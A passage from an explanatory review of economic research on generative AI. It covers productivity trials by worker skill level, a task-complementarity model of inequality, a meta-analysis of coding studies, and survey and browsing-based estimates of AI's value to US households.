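| Study | Who ran, funded or supplied it |
| --- | --- |
| Peng and colleagues | Staff of Microsoft and its subsidiary GitHub, which sells Copilot, with an academic from MIT |
| Cui and colleagues | Microsoft, Accenture and a third company ran the trials |
| Demirer and colleagues | Academics, with funding from Wharton's Mack Institute and the Chicago AI Incubator, and internal Microsoft data |
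| He and colleagues | Mostly academics; the company supplied data but took no part in the analysis; the lead author has since joined Microsoft |
| Shen and Tamkin | Anthropic, partly through its fellowship programme |
| Liu and colleagues | Academics, with a US National Science Foundation fellowship and support from an individual |
| Yao | A business-school professor who also holds a post as an Amazon Scholar |
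| METR | METR ran both trials and paid the developers |

It helps to ask which result a study's sponsor would have wanted. Anthropic sells coding assistants, so it had little commercial reason to want Shen and Tamkin's finding that such assistants impair learning. That makes deliberate slant in the study less likely, although its sample of 52 people is still small. Microsoft and GitHub had good reason to welcome the 55.8% speedup. An evaluator need not doubt the timing, but should ask whether the trial's one task, writing a small web server from scratch, resembles most programmers' work.

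Selective publication can mislead even when every trial is run honestly. Suppose a tool truly raises output by 10%, and its supplier runs five trials, each with a standard error of 10 percentage points. If the supplier publishes only the best result, the published gain will average about 22%. The evaluator can ask for the results of every trial, and give more weight to studies with plans registered in advance, such as Shen and Tamkin's, or with released data, such as METR's.

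Agreement between studies is also weaker evidence when they share people or data. Cui and colleagues (26%) and Demirer and colleagues (36%) reached similar estimates for autocomplete, but Demirer and Musolff worked on both papers, and both papers relied on Microsoft's cooperation. A similar figure from a separate team using another company's data would be stronger evidence.

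## What studies of workers have found, group by group

Studies of AI at work differ on which workers gain most. In the early experiments, which used models released before 2025, weaker and newer workers usually gained more than strong ones. Fewer studies found the opposite, and some of those are just as old.

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) followed customer-support agents as their employer introduced an AI assistant. Cruces and colleagues summarise three other early experiments: one on professional writing by Noy and Zhang, one on management consultants by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, and a set of coding autocomplete trials combined by Cui and colleagues.

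Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) gave small-business owners in Kenya an AI adviser, and the weaker businesses did worse (*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*). Daniotti and three colleagues (2026) tracked programmers' public code and found gains only among experienced programmers (*Who is using AI to code?*). Anand and Idan (2026) tested students as stand-ins for new office workers and found that gains depended on how well the students used AI (*Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*).

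| Study | Participants and design | AI system | Average effect | Weaker or newer people | Stronger or more experienced people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | 5,172 support agents, gradual rollout | Adapted GPT-3, 2020–21 | 15% more problems solved per hour | +36% (bottom fifth) | No significant change (top fifth) |
| Noy and Zhang | 444 professionals, randomised | ChatGPT, early 2023 | Quality +0.45 SD, time −0.83 SD | Larger gains | Smaller gains |
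| Dell'Acqua and colleagues | 758 consultants, randomised | GPT-4, 2023 | 12.2% more tasks, 25.1% faster | +43% (bottom half) | +17% (top half) |
| Cui and colleagues | 4,867 developers, three randomised trials | Coding autocomplete, 2022–23 | 26% more tasks | Larger gains | Smaller gains |
| Otis and colleagues | 640 business owners, randomised | GPT-4, 2023 | None detected on revenue or profit | About −8% | About +15% |
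| Daniotti and colleagues | 100,097 US programmers, compared with themselves over time | Any coding AI, up to the end of 2024 | 3.6% more commits | No significant effect | +6.2% |
| Anand and Idan | 179 students, randomised | Free ChatGPT, version not given | Exam score of 56%, against 48% | Small gains or none for people with little skill in using AI | Large gains for people with more of that skill |

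For the last two columns, some studies grouped workers by past performance and others by experience. These groupings can differ, because a beginner can be better at the job than a veteran. The percentages also measure different outcomes, so they are not comparable between rows.

### Where weaker workers gained more

The agents in Brynjolfsson and colleagues' study, most of them in the Philippines, answered small businesses' technical questions for a large American software company. The AI assistant suggested replies based on each chat, and the agent could use, edit or ignore them. Its developers had trained GPT-3 further on old support chats, giving extra weight to those handled by top performers.

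Before they had the assistant, agents solved about two problems an hour. The assistant raised this rate by 0.3 on average, by 0.5 among the least skilled fifth, and by 0.7 among agents in their first month. Agents with more than a year's experience solved no more problems an hour than before. New agents who had the assistant from the start solved 2.5 problems an hour after two months, a rate that agents without it took eight to ten months to reach.

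With the assistant, the most skilled agents finished a slightly smaller share of their chats successfully, and their customers were slightly less satisfied. But these agents still followed more of its suggestions over time, and this increase was as fast as among other agents. Brynjolfsson and colleagues think they may have been distracted, or may have accepted adequate suggestions to avoid the effort of writing better ones. In the Alibaba experiment, Ni and colleagues also saw signs that an assistant disrupted the routines of top agents.

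Managers chose which agents got the assistant, rather than assigning it at random, and the agents they chose had already been solving more problems per hour than those who never received it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore used difference-in-differences, with agents who did not yet have the assistant as the comparison. They also checked for regression to the mean and found that output rose in the top, middle and bottom thirds of agents. This only partly rules out regression, because a general rise can hide some of it. The results by length of service don't have this problem.

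Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave Boston Consulting Group consultants 18 tasks that GPT-4 could handle well. The bottom half improved by 43% and the top half by 17%. The same gain in points is a larger percentage for someone who starts with a lower score, but the gap in points would also have narrowed unless the top half's starting score was more than two and a half times the bottom half's.

None of these four studies used a model comparable to those available at the end of 2026. The Argentine experiment of late 2025, which used GPT-4.1, also found levelling, but it tested only one short task.

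### Where stronger workers gained more

Otis and colleagues' participants ran their own businesses, so they asked the AI adviser open-ended questions about how to make more money. The journal version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports that the average effect on revenue and profit was statistically indistinguishable from zero. But in an earlier version, Otis and colleagues reported that businesses that had been doing well gained about 15%, while those doing badly lost about 8%. If the two groups were the same size, the average gain would be 3.5%, which could easily go undetected in a trial of 640 small businesses.

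The owners of strong and weak businesses asked the AI similar questions and received similar advice. The gap came from which advice they chose and how they carried it out.

Daniotti and colleagues trained a program to recognise AI-written code and applied it to public Python projects from 2019 to 2024. They compared each US programmer's output in quarters with more and less AI use, rather than running an experiment. A programmer who went from using no AI to having it write 29% of their code, the US average at the end of 2024, made 3.6% more commits. Senior programmers made 6.2% more. AI use had no significant effect for early-career programmers, although people new to GitHub used AI for more of their code (37%) than the most experienced did (27%).

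The comparison controls for lasting differences between people, but a programmer might use more AI in a quarter because there is more code to write. Mistakes in recognising AI code also make the estimated effects too small, and would underestimate beginners' gains more if the program made more mistakes on their code. Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* quotes Daniotti as saying that beginners "hardly benefit at all". The evidence doesn't support a claim that strong, because an effect that is not statistically significant may still be real. Demirer and colleagues, who also used GitHub data, found the largest percentage gains among the least active developers, though someone who is inactive on GitHub can have years of experience.

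Anand and Idan asked students, mostly engineering undergraduates, to spend at least three hours a day for three days learning how large language models work. One group could use only the free version of ChatGPT, and the other could use anything except a language model. The ChatGPT group scored higher on the final exam. Skill in prompting the AI and checking its answers significantly predicted who gained, while grades and pretest scores did not. Students who began with little knowledge gained more than others if they had this skill, and much less if they lacked it.

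This finding is the least secure of the seven. The paper describes skill in using AI as self-assessed in one place and as inferred from the students' behaviour in another. The exam was about language models, so students who were good at using them may have found the subject easier to learn anyway. Twenty people in the comparison group dropped out before the exam, compared with nine in the ChatGPT group. This would make the measured benefit of ChatGPT too small if those who left the comparison group were the weaker students, or too large if they were the stronger ones. The sample of 179 people is also too small to show that grades make no difference.

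### Why AI narrows some gaps and widens others

One explanation for levelling is that the AI system supplies expertise that weaker workers lack and stronger workers already have. The customer-support results fit this explanation well. Low-skilled agents began to write more like high-skilled ones, and the assistant saved the most time on moderately rare problems. Agents had seldom practised these problems, but they appeared often enough in the assistant's training data. Agents who followed the most suggestions in their first month gained about 25%, and those who followed the fewest gained 10%, although agents who chose to follow more suggestions may have differed in other ways.

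The same explanation applies to a study of taxi drivers that Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe. An older kind of AI suggested routes where customers were likely to be waiting, which cut drivers' search time by 5%. The least experienced drivers benefited most, presumably because experienced ones already knew where to go.

But GPT-4 could also offer more business knowledge than a struggling shopkeeper is likely to have, and the weaker Kenyan businesses still lost money. A second explanation is that users have to judge the AI's advice, and people who know the work are better at this. A taxi driver can follow the suggested route, but an owner given ten ideas for raising profits has to work out which would suit the business. Daniotti and colleagues suggest something similar about senior programmers, who should be quicker to spot mistakes in AI-written code.

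How much judgement matters depends on how often the AI is wrong. Suppose an expert can solve 80 out of 100 problems alone and a novice can solve 50, and both get an AI adviser. The novice follows all of its advice. The expert recognises every wrong answer and solves 80% of those problems unaided.

| AI adviser | Novice solves | Expert solves | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 50 | 80 | 30 |
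| Right 40% of the time | 40 | 88 | 48 |
| Right 70% of the time | 70 | 94 | 24 |
| Right 90% of the time | 90 | 98 | 8 |

An adviser that is right 40% of the time harms the novice and helps the expert, as in Kenya. One that is right 90% of the time helps both and nearly closes the gap between them, as in Argentina. The gap widens if the adviser is right less than 62.5% of the time and narrows if it is right more often. In practice, experts miss some errors and novices catch some, but the example shows how the same two workers could produce either result.

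Besides the 18 tasks that suited GPT-4, Dell'Acqua and colleagues set one that they had designed to be beyond its ability, which required combining company data with interviews. Consultants with AI were 19 percentage points less likely to get it right than those without. This shows that using AI can worsen performance on a task outside its ability, but not that weaker consultants were harmed more.

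The task in Argentina was well within GPT-4.1's ability, and Cruces and colleagues found that people who relied heavily on the assistant did well even when they put in little effort themselves. Even so, more educated participants wrote more detailed prompts and organised the work better, which helps explain why AI did not close the whole gap between them and less educated participants. Their skill in using AI mattered less than the help that AI gave everyone.

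### How a gap can shrink and then grow

If wrong answers were the only source of widening, better models would steadily reduce the problem. Benzell and Myers (2026), in *Automation Experiments and Inequality*, show why the gap might nevertheless grow again. In their model, a job consists of several tasks, and workers have a separate skill level for each. A worker hands a task to the AI only if the AI is better at it. In the simplest version there are two tasks, and

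**Output = √(skill at task 1 × skill at task 2)**

where the AI's skill replaces the worker's own in any task that the worker hands over. The tasks depend on each other, so being better at one makes skill at the other worth more.

Suppose support agents diagnose faults and calm angry customers. A strong agent has a skill of 9 at diagnosis and 16 at calming customers, and a weak agent has 1 and 4. Their outputs are √(9 × 16) = 12 and √(1 × 4) = 2. The company then introduces an AI system that can only diagnose.

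| AI's skill at diagnosis | Strong agent's output | Weak agent's output | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No AI | 12 | 2 | 10 |
| 4 | 12 | 4 | 8 |
| 9 | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| 16 | 16 | 8 | 8 |
| 36 | 24 | 12 | 12 |

At first only the weak agent uses the AI, so the gap shrinks. Once the AI is better at diagnosis than the strong agent, both use it, and any remaining difference comes from how well they calm customers. Further improvements in diagnosis then help the strong agent more, and the gap grows past its original size. The ratio between the agents, however, falls from 6 to 2 and stays there, so an evaluator who measured in percentages would see no widening.

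The result changes if the agent with the higher output is better at one task but worse at the other. Suppose one agent has a skill of 25 at diagnosis and 1 at calming customers, for an output of 5, and a colleague has 1 and 9, for an output of 3. An AI system with a skill of 4 at calming customers helps only the first agent, whose output doubles to 10. If its skill of 4 is at diagnosis instead, it helps only the colleague, whose output rises to 6. The gap between them shrinks from 2 to 1, but the colleague is now ahead. Benzell and Myers therefore recommend following individuals, because comparing the overall spread before and after would not show that the two had swapped places.

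Benzell and Myers use the model to interpret ten experiments and natural experiments. AI narrowed the gap between workers in seven of them, which covered advertising copy, legal work, coding, consulting, writing, customer support and taxi driving. It widened the gap in the other three, which covered investment analysis, entrepreneurship and debating. They suggest that narrowing has been more common because AI was better than the worst workers but not yet better than the best, and because people who are good at one kind of mental work tend to be good at others.

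That is plausible, but the model can't explain every result in the table of studies. It assumes that workers know when the AI is better than they are, so using it can never make them worse off. But the weaker Kenyan businesses and the consultants on the unsuitable task got worse results. Benzell and Myers acknowledge that the assumption matters.

### Evidence that would separate the explanations

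Most of these studies compared people who had one AI system with people who had none. Researchers would learn more about causes from a trial that also varied the system or the help that came with it.

A company could test whether AI helps weak workers by passing on the methods of strong ones. It could give half its workers an assistant trained on top performers' chats and the other half one trained on average chats. If weak workers gained equally from both, the strong workers' methods would not explain the gain. Specialists could also remove the wrong suggestions for a randomly chosen half of users, which should help novices far more than experts if novices had been following bad advice. Finally, the evaluator could have the AI do each task alone and check whether using it worsens people's results mainly on the tasks it fails.

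Testing Benzell and Myers' account takes longer because it requires measuring each worker's skill and the AI's skill at each part of the job, then repeating the trial with better models. The gap in output between strong and weak workers should start to grow at about the point where the AI overtakes the strong workers. Demirer and colleagues came closest to a repeat when they compared several generations of coding tools, and the least active developers had the largest percentage gains with every generation. This doesn't contradict Benzell and Myers' account, because in the example with the two support agents, the weak agent's percentage gain over having no AI remains larger even while the gap in output is growing.

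Anand and Idan gave some of the less knowledgeable ChatGPT users a list of topics to study, in a recommended order. Those students averaged 45% on the exam, compared with 38% for similar students without the list, and their scores were less spread out (an SD of 14 points instead of 22). Another group had to study for an extra hour a day and scored no higher. The benefit of the list was only weakly significant, but it suggests that not knowing what to ask held some beginners back. In Kenya, by contrast, strong and weak businesses asked similar questions, so a list of questions probably wouldn't have helped the weaker ones much.

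### What an average over programming studies means

When studies disagree, researchers often combine them in a meta-analysis, a weighted average of their results. Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues (2026) did this for programming in *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning*. Their productivity analysis combined 16 estimates from 14 studies published between 2022 and 2025.

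The average effect was *g* = 0.33, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.09 to 0.58. Hedges' *g* is the difference between two groups' averages, measured in standard deviations and corrected slightly for small studies. If output follows a bell curve, an effect of 0.33 would move a programmer from the middle to ahead of about 63% of those without AI. The interval excludes zero, so AI raised productivity on average across these studies.

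The studies also have an *I*² of 99%, meaning that 99% of the variation between their results comes from real differences in the effect rather than sampling error. An *I*² of 0% would mean that the results varied no more than chance would produce. A more common formula gives about 93% for the same data, which also indicates that the effect itself differed between studies.

The confidence interval shows the uncertainty in the average effect, not the range of effects that programmers can expect. Maier and colleagues estimate that the true effects have a variance of 0.22 between settings, which is a standard deviation of about 0.47. If those effects follow a bell curve, 95% of them lie between about −0.6 and 1.25, and AI slows work down in roughly a quarter of settings.

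| Setting | Average effect (*g*) | Significantly different from zero? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Laboratory | 0.73 | Yes |
| Companies | 0.19 | No |
| Open-source projects | 0.01 | No |

The 0.33 average combines work at software companies with short laboratory exercises and volunteer projects. It depends on how many studies of each kind researchers published, so ten more laboratory experiments would raise it without any programmer becoming more productive. It also mixes outcomes, since some studies timed tasks and others counted commits or lines of code. A software company making plans would learn more from the few studies of companies, or from a trial of its own.

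The meta-analysis can't show which programmers gain most either. Results did not differ significantly between studies of students, experienced programmers and mixed groups, but there were few studies of each. Studies of students also tend to use different tasks and tools from studies of professionals, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of experience. A better method is to estimate the difference between novices and experts within each study and then combine those differences.

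When Maier and colleagues added the studies in order of publication, the average levelled off at about 0.33. They suggest that better models may not be the main source of productivity gains. But a running average changes slowly, and it can stay level even as tools improve if researchers move on to harder settings. Demirer and colleagues used the same method for each generation of tools and found that the gains grew.

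### Why levelling in a firm may not reduce inequality in a country

The people in a company trial are more alike than people in the general population, so Cruces and colleagues ran their experiment outside firms. A trial among support agents can show whether the worst agents have caught up with the best, but not whether agents as a group have caught up with lawyers.

Suppose an economy consists of two call-centre agents, who produce work worth £20,000 and £30,000 a year, and two lawyers, who produce £80,000 and £100,000. With AI, the agents produce £26,000 and £30,000, and the lawyers £110,000 and £116,000. The gap between the agents falls from £10,000 to £4,000, and the gap between the lawyers from £20,000 to £6,000. But the gap between the average agent and the average lawyer grows from £65,000 to £85,000. Separate trials in the call centre and the law firm would both find levelling, even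 though inequality among the four people, measured in pounds, had risen.

In *AI Narrows Performance Gaps*, Lichtinger reports suggestive evidence that predicted gains are larger in occupations that need more expertise. He also points out that juniors and seniors do the same task in experiments but different ones in real jobs. Juniors' usual tasks are more routine and more exposed to AI, so a junior can gain more than a senior in an experiment and still be easier to replace.

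The correlation between skills can also differ between a firm and the country as a whole. Benzell and Myers found a correlation of 0.61 between the mathematical and verbal college-entrance scores of 1,618 employed Americans. But a firm that hires people of similar overall ability will employ few who are excellent at both or poor at both, so its employees who are better at math may be worse at writing. An AI system that writes well would then help the firm's best mathematicians, while in the whole population it would mostly help people who are weak at both skills. In Benzell and Myers' model of hiring, the correlation within firms is always negative, but they expect the effect to be weaker in real firms because hiring is less tidy.

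Inequality could also fall across a country for reasons that a company trial can't detect. Althoff and Reichardt's *Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage* (2026) models a whole economy in which AI narrows wage inequality, mainly by simplifying tasks so that less skilled people can compete for jobs previously closed to them. Those people also face the highest cost of adopting AI, which reduces the effect but doesn't remove it. Hosseini and Lichtinger's *Generative AI and Occupational Entry Barriers* (2026) adds that when an occupation becomes easier to enter, more people compete for its jobs, which can hold down wages even as each worker produces more. The results of both models depend on people changing occupations, whereas participants in a company trial keep the same job.

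## Valuing benefits to people at home

Company trials don't measure what AI does for people at home, where they might use a chatbot to plan a holiday or make sense of a letter from the tax office. Nobody counts output at home, and most people pay nothing for the tools. Economists therefore ask people how much they would have to be paid to give AI up, or look at how they spend their time once they have it.

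### Why GDP misses free tools

Gross domestic product (GDP), the usual measure of a country's income, adds up goods and services at the prices people pay for them. AI raises GDP when companies build data centres or people buy subscriptions, but a free answer from a chatbot adds nothing. Suppose a family stops buying a $40 tax guide and a $60 recipe app because a free chatbot replaces both. The family's recorded spending on this kind of help falls by $100, even if the help has improved. GDP also leaves out unpaid work at home, so an hour saved on a child's school forms doesn't count either.

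Federal Reserve staff found that AI's effects on US productivity growth appear small so far (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, 2026). Gains at home could still be large, because productivity statistics don't cover them.

Consumer surplus does cover them:

**Consumer surplus = the most a buyer would pay − the price**

Someone who would pay up to $15 for an umbrella and gets it for $6 has a surplus of $9. For things people already have, researchers can ask for their willingness to accept, which is the smallest payment they would take to give the thing up. As Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* explains, this amount already accounts for the price. Someone who values a $20 monthly subscription at $50 a month should accept $30 to go without it, because they also save the $20. This doesn't hold for people whose employer pays,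 because they don't save the $20.

### From one question to $172 billion

Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, valued AI tools in the United States using willingness to accept. In March 2026 they surveyed 2,000 adults who had used generative AI, and kept 1,908 after cleaning the data. Each person saw one amount, drawn at random from $1, $10, $20, $50, $100, $200 and $500, and said whether they would give up all AI tools for a month in exchange for it.

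The researchers then fitted a smooth curve to the answers:

Share accepting *p* dollars = 1 / (1 + e^−(α + β ln *p*))

α sets the general level of acceptance, and β sets how quickly acceptance rises with the offer. The median valuation is the offer that half of users would accept, or e^(−α/β). The mean is the area, from $0 to $500, under the curve showing the share of users who refuse each offer. This area gives the mean because someone who values AI at $30 refuses every offer below $30, and so adds $30 to the total that is averaged across users.

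Collis's *Measuring the consumer benefits of digital technologies and AI* gives the raw answers to an earlier survey with slightly different offers. The last column of the table shows a rough version of the area calculation, made by joining the points with straight lines and assuming everyone would refuse $0.

| Offer | Share who refused | Amount added to the mean |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $1 | 55.9% | $0.80 |
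| $3 | 50.6% | $1.10 |
| $7 | 46.5% | $1.90 |
| $20 | 42.1% | $5.80 |
| $55 | 28.4% | $12.30 |
| $150 | 27.5% | $26.60 |
| $400 | 12.2% | $49.60 |

Between $150 and $400, for example, an average of 19.85% refuse, and 0.1985 × $250 = $49.60. The column adds up to $98, which matches the published mean. Half of that comes from the last row, which depends on how a few hundred people answered the two highest offers.

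The median must lie between $3 and $7, because the share of people who refuse falls below half in that range. The 2026 paper gives the 2025 median as $3.39 in one place and $2.27 in another. Only $3.39 fits the raw answers, if they come from the same survey. They probably do, since the raw answers and the paper's survey have the same mean, $98, although Collis dates the survey to the end of 2024 and the paper dates it to July 2025.

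By March 2026 the mean had risen to $124.50 a month and the median to about $11. Brynjolfsson and colleagues multiplied the mean by the number of users, which they estimated as 56% of the 206 million Americans aged 18 to 64:

**$124.50 × 115.33 million users × 12 months = $172 billion a year**

The same calculation for 2025, with $98 and 98.78 million users, gives $116 billion. Of the $56 billion increase, about $31 billion comes from higher valuations, $19 billion from additional users, and the rest from the combination of the two. The 2025 total uses the share of adults who were using AI early that year, which was 48%. By August the share was 55%, and using that figure would raise the 2025 total to $133 billion and reduce the growth in the total from 48% to 29%.

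In July 2026, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab put the total at $183 billion. Value per user had fallen slightly since March, so the increase came from new users, who must have numbered at least seven million. The fall may be due to chance, which could move the mean by about $10 with two or three hundred people per offer.

### Who values AI most

The gap between the mean and the median shows how concentrated the value is. Half of users value AI at $11.48 a month or less, so they contribute at most 0.5 × $11.48 = $5.74 to the $124.50 mean, or less than 5% of the total. The other half must average at least $237 a month. The median suggests that the typical user gets less than $140 a year from AI, though readers could take the $172 billion headline figure to mean well over $1,000.

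How often people use AI is the best predictor of how much they value it. After adjusting for other characteristics, Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that the median monthly valuation is $36.90 higher for regular users than for infrequent ones, $9.40 higher for men than for women, and $9.10 higher for people who use AI at work. Older users also value it more. Income and degrees make little difference.

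But the result for income depends on what the researchers hold constant. They estimated how much each characteristic changes the chance of accepting the same offer, first using demographic characteristics alone, then also accounting for how people use AI. A lower chance of accepting means a higher valuation.

| Group | Demographics only (percentage points) | Also accounting for use (percentage points) |
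| --- | --- | --- |
| Women, compared with men | +11.0 | +6.5 |
| Asian users, compared with white users | −10.4 | −10.1 |
| Black users, compared with white users | −7.9 | −3.9 (not significant) |
| Users outside urban areas, compared with urban users | +6.3 | +2.8 (not significant) |
| College graduates, compared with others | −2.3 (not significant) | +1.8 (not significant) |

Income follows the same pattern as living outside urban areas. Users with higher incomes valued AI significantly more in the first analysis, but the difference roughly halved and was no longer significant in the second, which held use constant. So rich and poor people who use AI in the same way seem to value it about equally. But richer people may benefit more partly because they use AI more, and holding use constant excludes that part of the difference.

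The result for age also describes only users. If 20% of older people use AI and value it at $150 each, the average benefit is $30 per older person. If 60% of younger people use it and value it at $100 each, the average benefit is $60 per younger person, even though each older user values it more.

### What people pay

Payments are firmer evidence than survey answers, and they show larger differences by income. *Competition in Generative AI* (Egan, Russel and colleagues, 2026) analysed the card transactions of 174 million US consumers. In April 2026, 2.9% of them paid for at least one service from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI. People earning over $200,000 were 1.7 times as likely to pay as those earning under $50,000, and people under 55 were 1.8 times as likely as those aged 55 or over.

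In the UK, about one adult in twenty pays for AI, according to the University of Warwick's *UK consumer spending on AI now over £1 billion per year* (2026). Subscriptions are nearly twice as common among the best-paid fifth as among the worst-paid fifth, and five times as common among people under 30 as among people over 60. Among new subscribers, men once outnumbered women three to one, but by 2026 the ratio was 1.2 to one. The earnings gap between new subscribers and the average worker also fell, from 70% to 30%.

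A payment shows that a service is worth at least its price to the buyer, but not how much more, or what the free version is worth to people who don't pay. Payments also depend more on ability to pay than willingness to accept does, since someone with no spare money can't spend $20 on a subscription but can still refuse an offer of $20 to give up a free chatbot.

### Objections to the $172 billion

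Nobody in the survey had to give anything up, so people had no reason to think hard about the answer. The obvious solution is to make some of the offers real. In *Using Massive Online Choice Experiments to Measure Changes in Well-being*, Brynjolfsson, Eggers and Collis (2018) compared their choice experiments with ones in which people had to give up Facebook for money, and judged that the results broadly agreed. But Collis reports that valuations of Facebook were 3.5 times as high with real stakes as with hypothetical ones. Hypothetical answers may therefore be better for comparing groups or years than for calculating a total in dollars, and even those comparisons are reliable only if the error is similar in each group or year.

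*PRISM-X* (2026), a study of personalised AI models, asked participants to state the most they would pay for a week's access to each of four assistants. The bids had real stakes because the researchers then picked one assistant at random and let only those who had bid at least what it cost to provide buy access at that cost. A bid doesn't change the price, so participants do best by bidding what access is worth to them. If access is worth £5 to someone and costs £3, a bid of £2 loses them a £2 gain. If it costs £7, a bid of £8 makes them pay £2 more than it is worth to them.

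Researchers can also offer people real money to give up AI. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) recruited 2,895 regular ChatGPT users who were willing to stop using AI for $40 a week, and randomly assigned them to stop for either 14 days or one day. Stopping reduced loneliness and increased social interaction, so people who wanted $40 a week to go without AI could be better off without it in some respects. Willingness to accept measures how much people want to keep something, which is not always how much it improves their lives. However, the trial left out anyone who would have refused $40, and those people may gain more from AI.

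The respondents also came from Prolific, a website where people take part in paid studies, and they may use AI more than other Americans do. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that they survey only users and take the number of users from a separate survey. That keeps the panel from inflating the number of users, but it could still inflate the value per user. In their sample, 25.5% had a paid subscription. If that were true of all users, about 14% of adults under 65 would have one, compared with 2.9% of consumers in the card data. Employers' subscriptions and products from other companies explain part of the difference, but a panel of unusually keen users would also produce it.

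The $500 cap has a large effect on the total. According to Brynjolfsson and colleagues, 12% of respondents refused even that amount, and the calculation counts each of them at $500. If they would have wanted $1,000 on average, the mean would rise by about 0.12 × $500 = $60, and the total to around $255 billion. But some of them may have clicked "no" without considering the money. If half of them valued AI as little as the median user does, the mean would fall by about $29, and the total to around $132 billion.

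The same sum of money means more to people who have less. A cleaner who is short on rent might give up a chatbot for $20 even though it helps her every day, while a lawyer might refuse $200 for one he rarely uses. If poor and rich users put the same dollar value on a chatbot, the poor users probably gain more well-being from it, which is a reason to weight dollar values by income before adding them up.

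The answers also depend on the question's wording. It asks about giving up all AI tools, and most people would accept much less to give up only ChatGPT because they could switch to a rival. It also assumes that everyone else keeps using AI. A student might refuse $100 mainly for fear of falling behind classmates, and would accept much less if the whole class gave it up. Finally, the question covers only one month. Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out that people might want more than twelve times as much to go without AI for a year.

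### Non-users and companies

The survey screened out anyone who had never used generative AI, so the $172 billion counts non-users' benefit as zero. In the formula for benefit per head, it covers uptake × effect on users but not spillovers. The mean across all adults aged 18 to 64 is 0.56 × $124.50, or about $70 a month, before any gain or loss to non-users. The total also leaves out users aged 65 and over, because the user count only includes people up to age 64.

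Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare their total with a July 2025 forecast by the research company Gartner, which put companies' worldwide consumer revenue for that year at $14.2 billion. They conclude that consumers receive most of the gains. Collis makes the same kind of comparison for 2024. He puts the surplus at $97 billion and revenue at about $7 billion, and calculates that about 93% of the gains went to consumers.

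These comparisons set consumers' net gain against companies' revenue, because surplus is what consumers have left after paying, but revenue doesn't subtract companies' costs. Suppose a user pays $10 a month for a chatbot, would need $40 a month on top of saving that fee to give it up, and costs the company $13 a month in computing. Comparing surplus with revenue gives the user 40 / (40 + 10) = 80% of the gain. But the user gains $40 and the company loses $3, so investors are paying for part of the user's benefit. That benefit may shrink if the company later raises its prices to make a profit.

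Competition between AI providers is better evidence of how much of the benefit consumers will keep. Egan and colleagues found that only 20% to 45% of customers stay with the same provider for a year, and that customers switch more often around major model releases. They conclude that companies will have little power to raise prices unless one company's quality becomes much better than the rest.

### What households do after adopting ChatGPT

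Instead of asking people questions, Blank, Schubert and Zhang (2026), in *The Household Impact of Generative AI*, studied web browsing records from home computers in more than 200,000 US households from 2021 to 2024. The households had let the market-research company Comscore install tracking software. A language model sorted 160,000 websites into productive ones (such as search engines, shops and homework sites), leisure ones (such as Facebook and Twitch) and mixed ones (such as YouTube).

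Comparing households that adopted ChatGPT with those that didn't would be misleading. Someone who loses their job may start using ChatGPT for cover letters and also spend more time on job sites, without one causing the other. Blank and colleagues therefore needed an instrument, which is something that made some households more likely to adopt ChatGPT but had no other connection with later changes in their browsing. They used the share of each household's browsing in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, that went to sites a chatbot could mostly replace, such as Wikipedia and the flashcard site Quizlet.

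The instrument works much like the random offer of an assistant in Argentina. Among households of similar age and income in the same area, those with more of this browsing in 2021 were more likely to have tried ChatGPT by the end of 2024, and their leisure browsing grew more between 2022 and 2024. Dividing the extra growth by the extra adoption gives the effect of using ChatGPT.

For each unit of the exposure measure, leisure browsing grew by an extra 0.029 on a logarithmic scale (about 3%) and adoption was 0.019 higher (1.9 percentage points). Dividing the first figure by the second gives about 1.5, which means that adopters' leisure browsing was about 4.5 times (e^1.5) what it would have been without adopting. Time on productive sites, including ChatGPT, did not change significantly. In the half-hours when households used ChatGPT, 80% of their browsing was on productive sites, so Blank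 and colleagues infer that ChatGPT sped up chores and left more time for fun.

This method is valid only if browsing in 2021 predicts adoption, which it clearly does, and affects later changes in browsing only through ChatGPT, which nobody can prove. More and less exposed households had similar trends in the year before ChatGPT's release, which is reassuring about the second condition. But a family that used homework sites in 2021 might turn to games in 2024 because the children have left school. Such families might also have adopted other chatbots, and the estimate for ChatGPT would then include the effects of those chatbots.

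The estimates are also imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for leisure browsing runs from about 1.1 to 18 times as much. The best estimate for productive browsing is no change, but the interval runs from a fall of more than half to more than a doubling.

### How much faster chores became

To estimate efficiency gains from browsing time, Blank and colleagues needed to know how people normally divide extra time online between leisure and productive browsing. They used rainy weather, which keeps people indoors. When rain raised total browsing by 10%, leisure browsing rose by about 14% and productive browsing by about 9%. Given how much leisure browsing grew after people adopted ChatGPT, productive browsing should therefore have grown to about 2.8 times its previous level. It barely grew, and in their model the difference is due to people finishing productive tasks faster. The implied efficiency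 gain is about 176%, or 76% if ChatGPT also made leisure browsing more efficient, but by half as much.

This result depends heavily on the model. Under other assumptions in the paper, the gain could be as low as 1%. The percentages are also "scaled" gains, which compress the actual ones. Undoing the scaling with the paper's middle setting implies that people did productive tasks roughly 30 to 500 times as fast, which is not believable for a whole category of browsing. The direction of the effect is plausible, but the 76% to 176% shouldn't be read as a measurement of time saved.

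Missing data may explain part of the problem. The records cover home computers but not phones, so a household that uses ChatGPT only on a phone counts as a non-adopter. If exposure raised adoption by twice as much as the records show, the effect would be 0.75 on the logarithmic scale instead of 1.5, and leisure browsing would have roughly doubled instead of growing 4.5-fold. A family that switched from watching television in the living room to watching it on a laptop would also appear to have gained leisure.

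Blank and colleagues estimate a single average effect for all adopters, so they can't show whether poorer or older households gain less from using ChatGPT. They do show that fewer of these households had tried it, and describe the gap as widening.

| Households that had ever used ChatGPT | End of 2023 | End of 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- |
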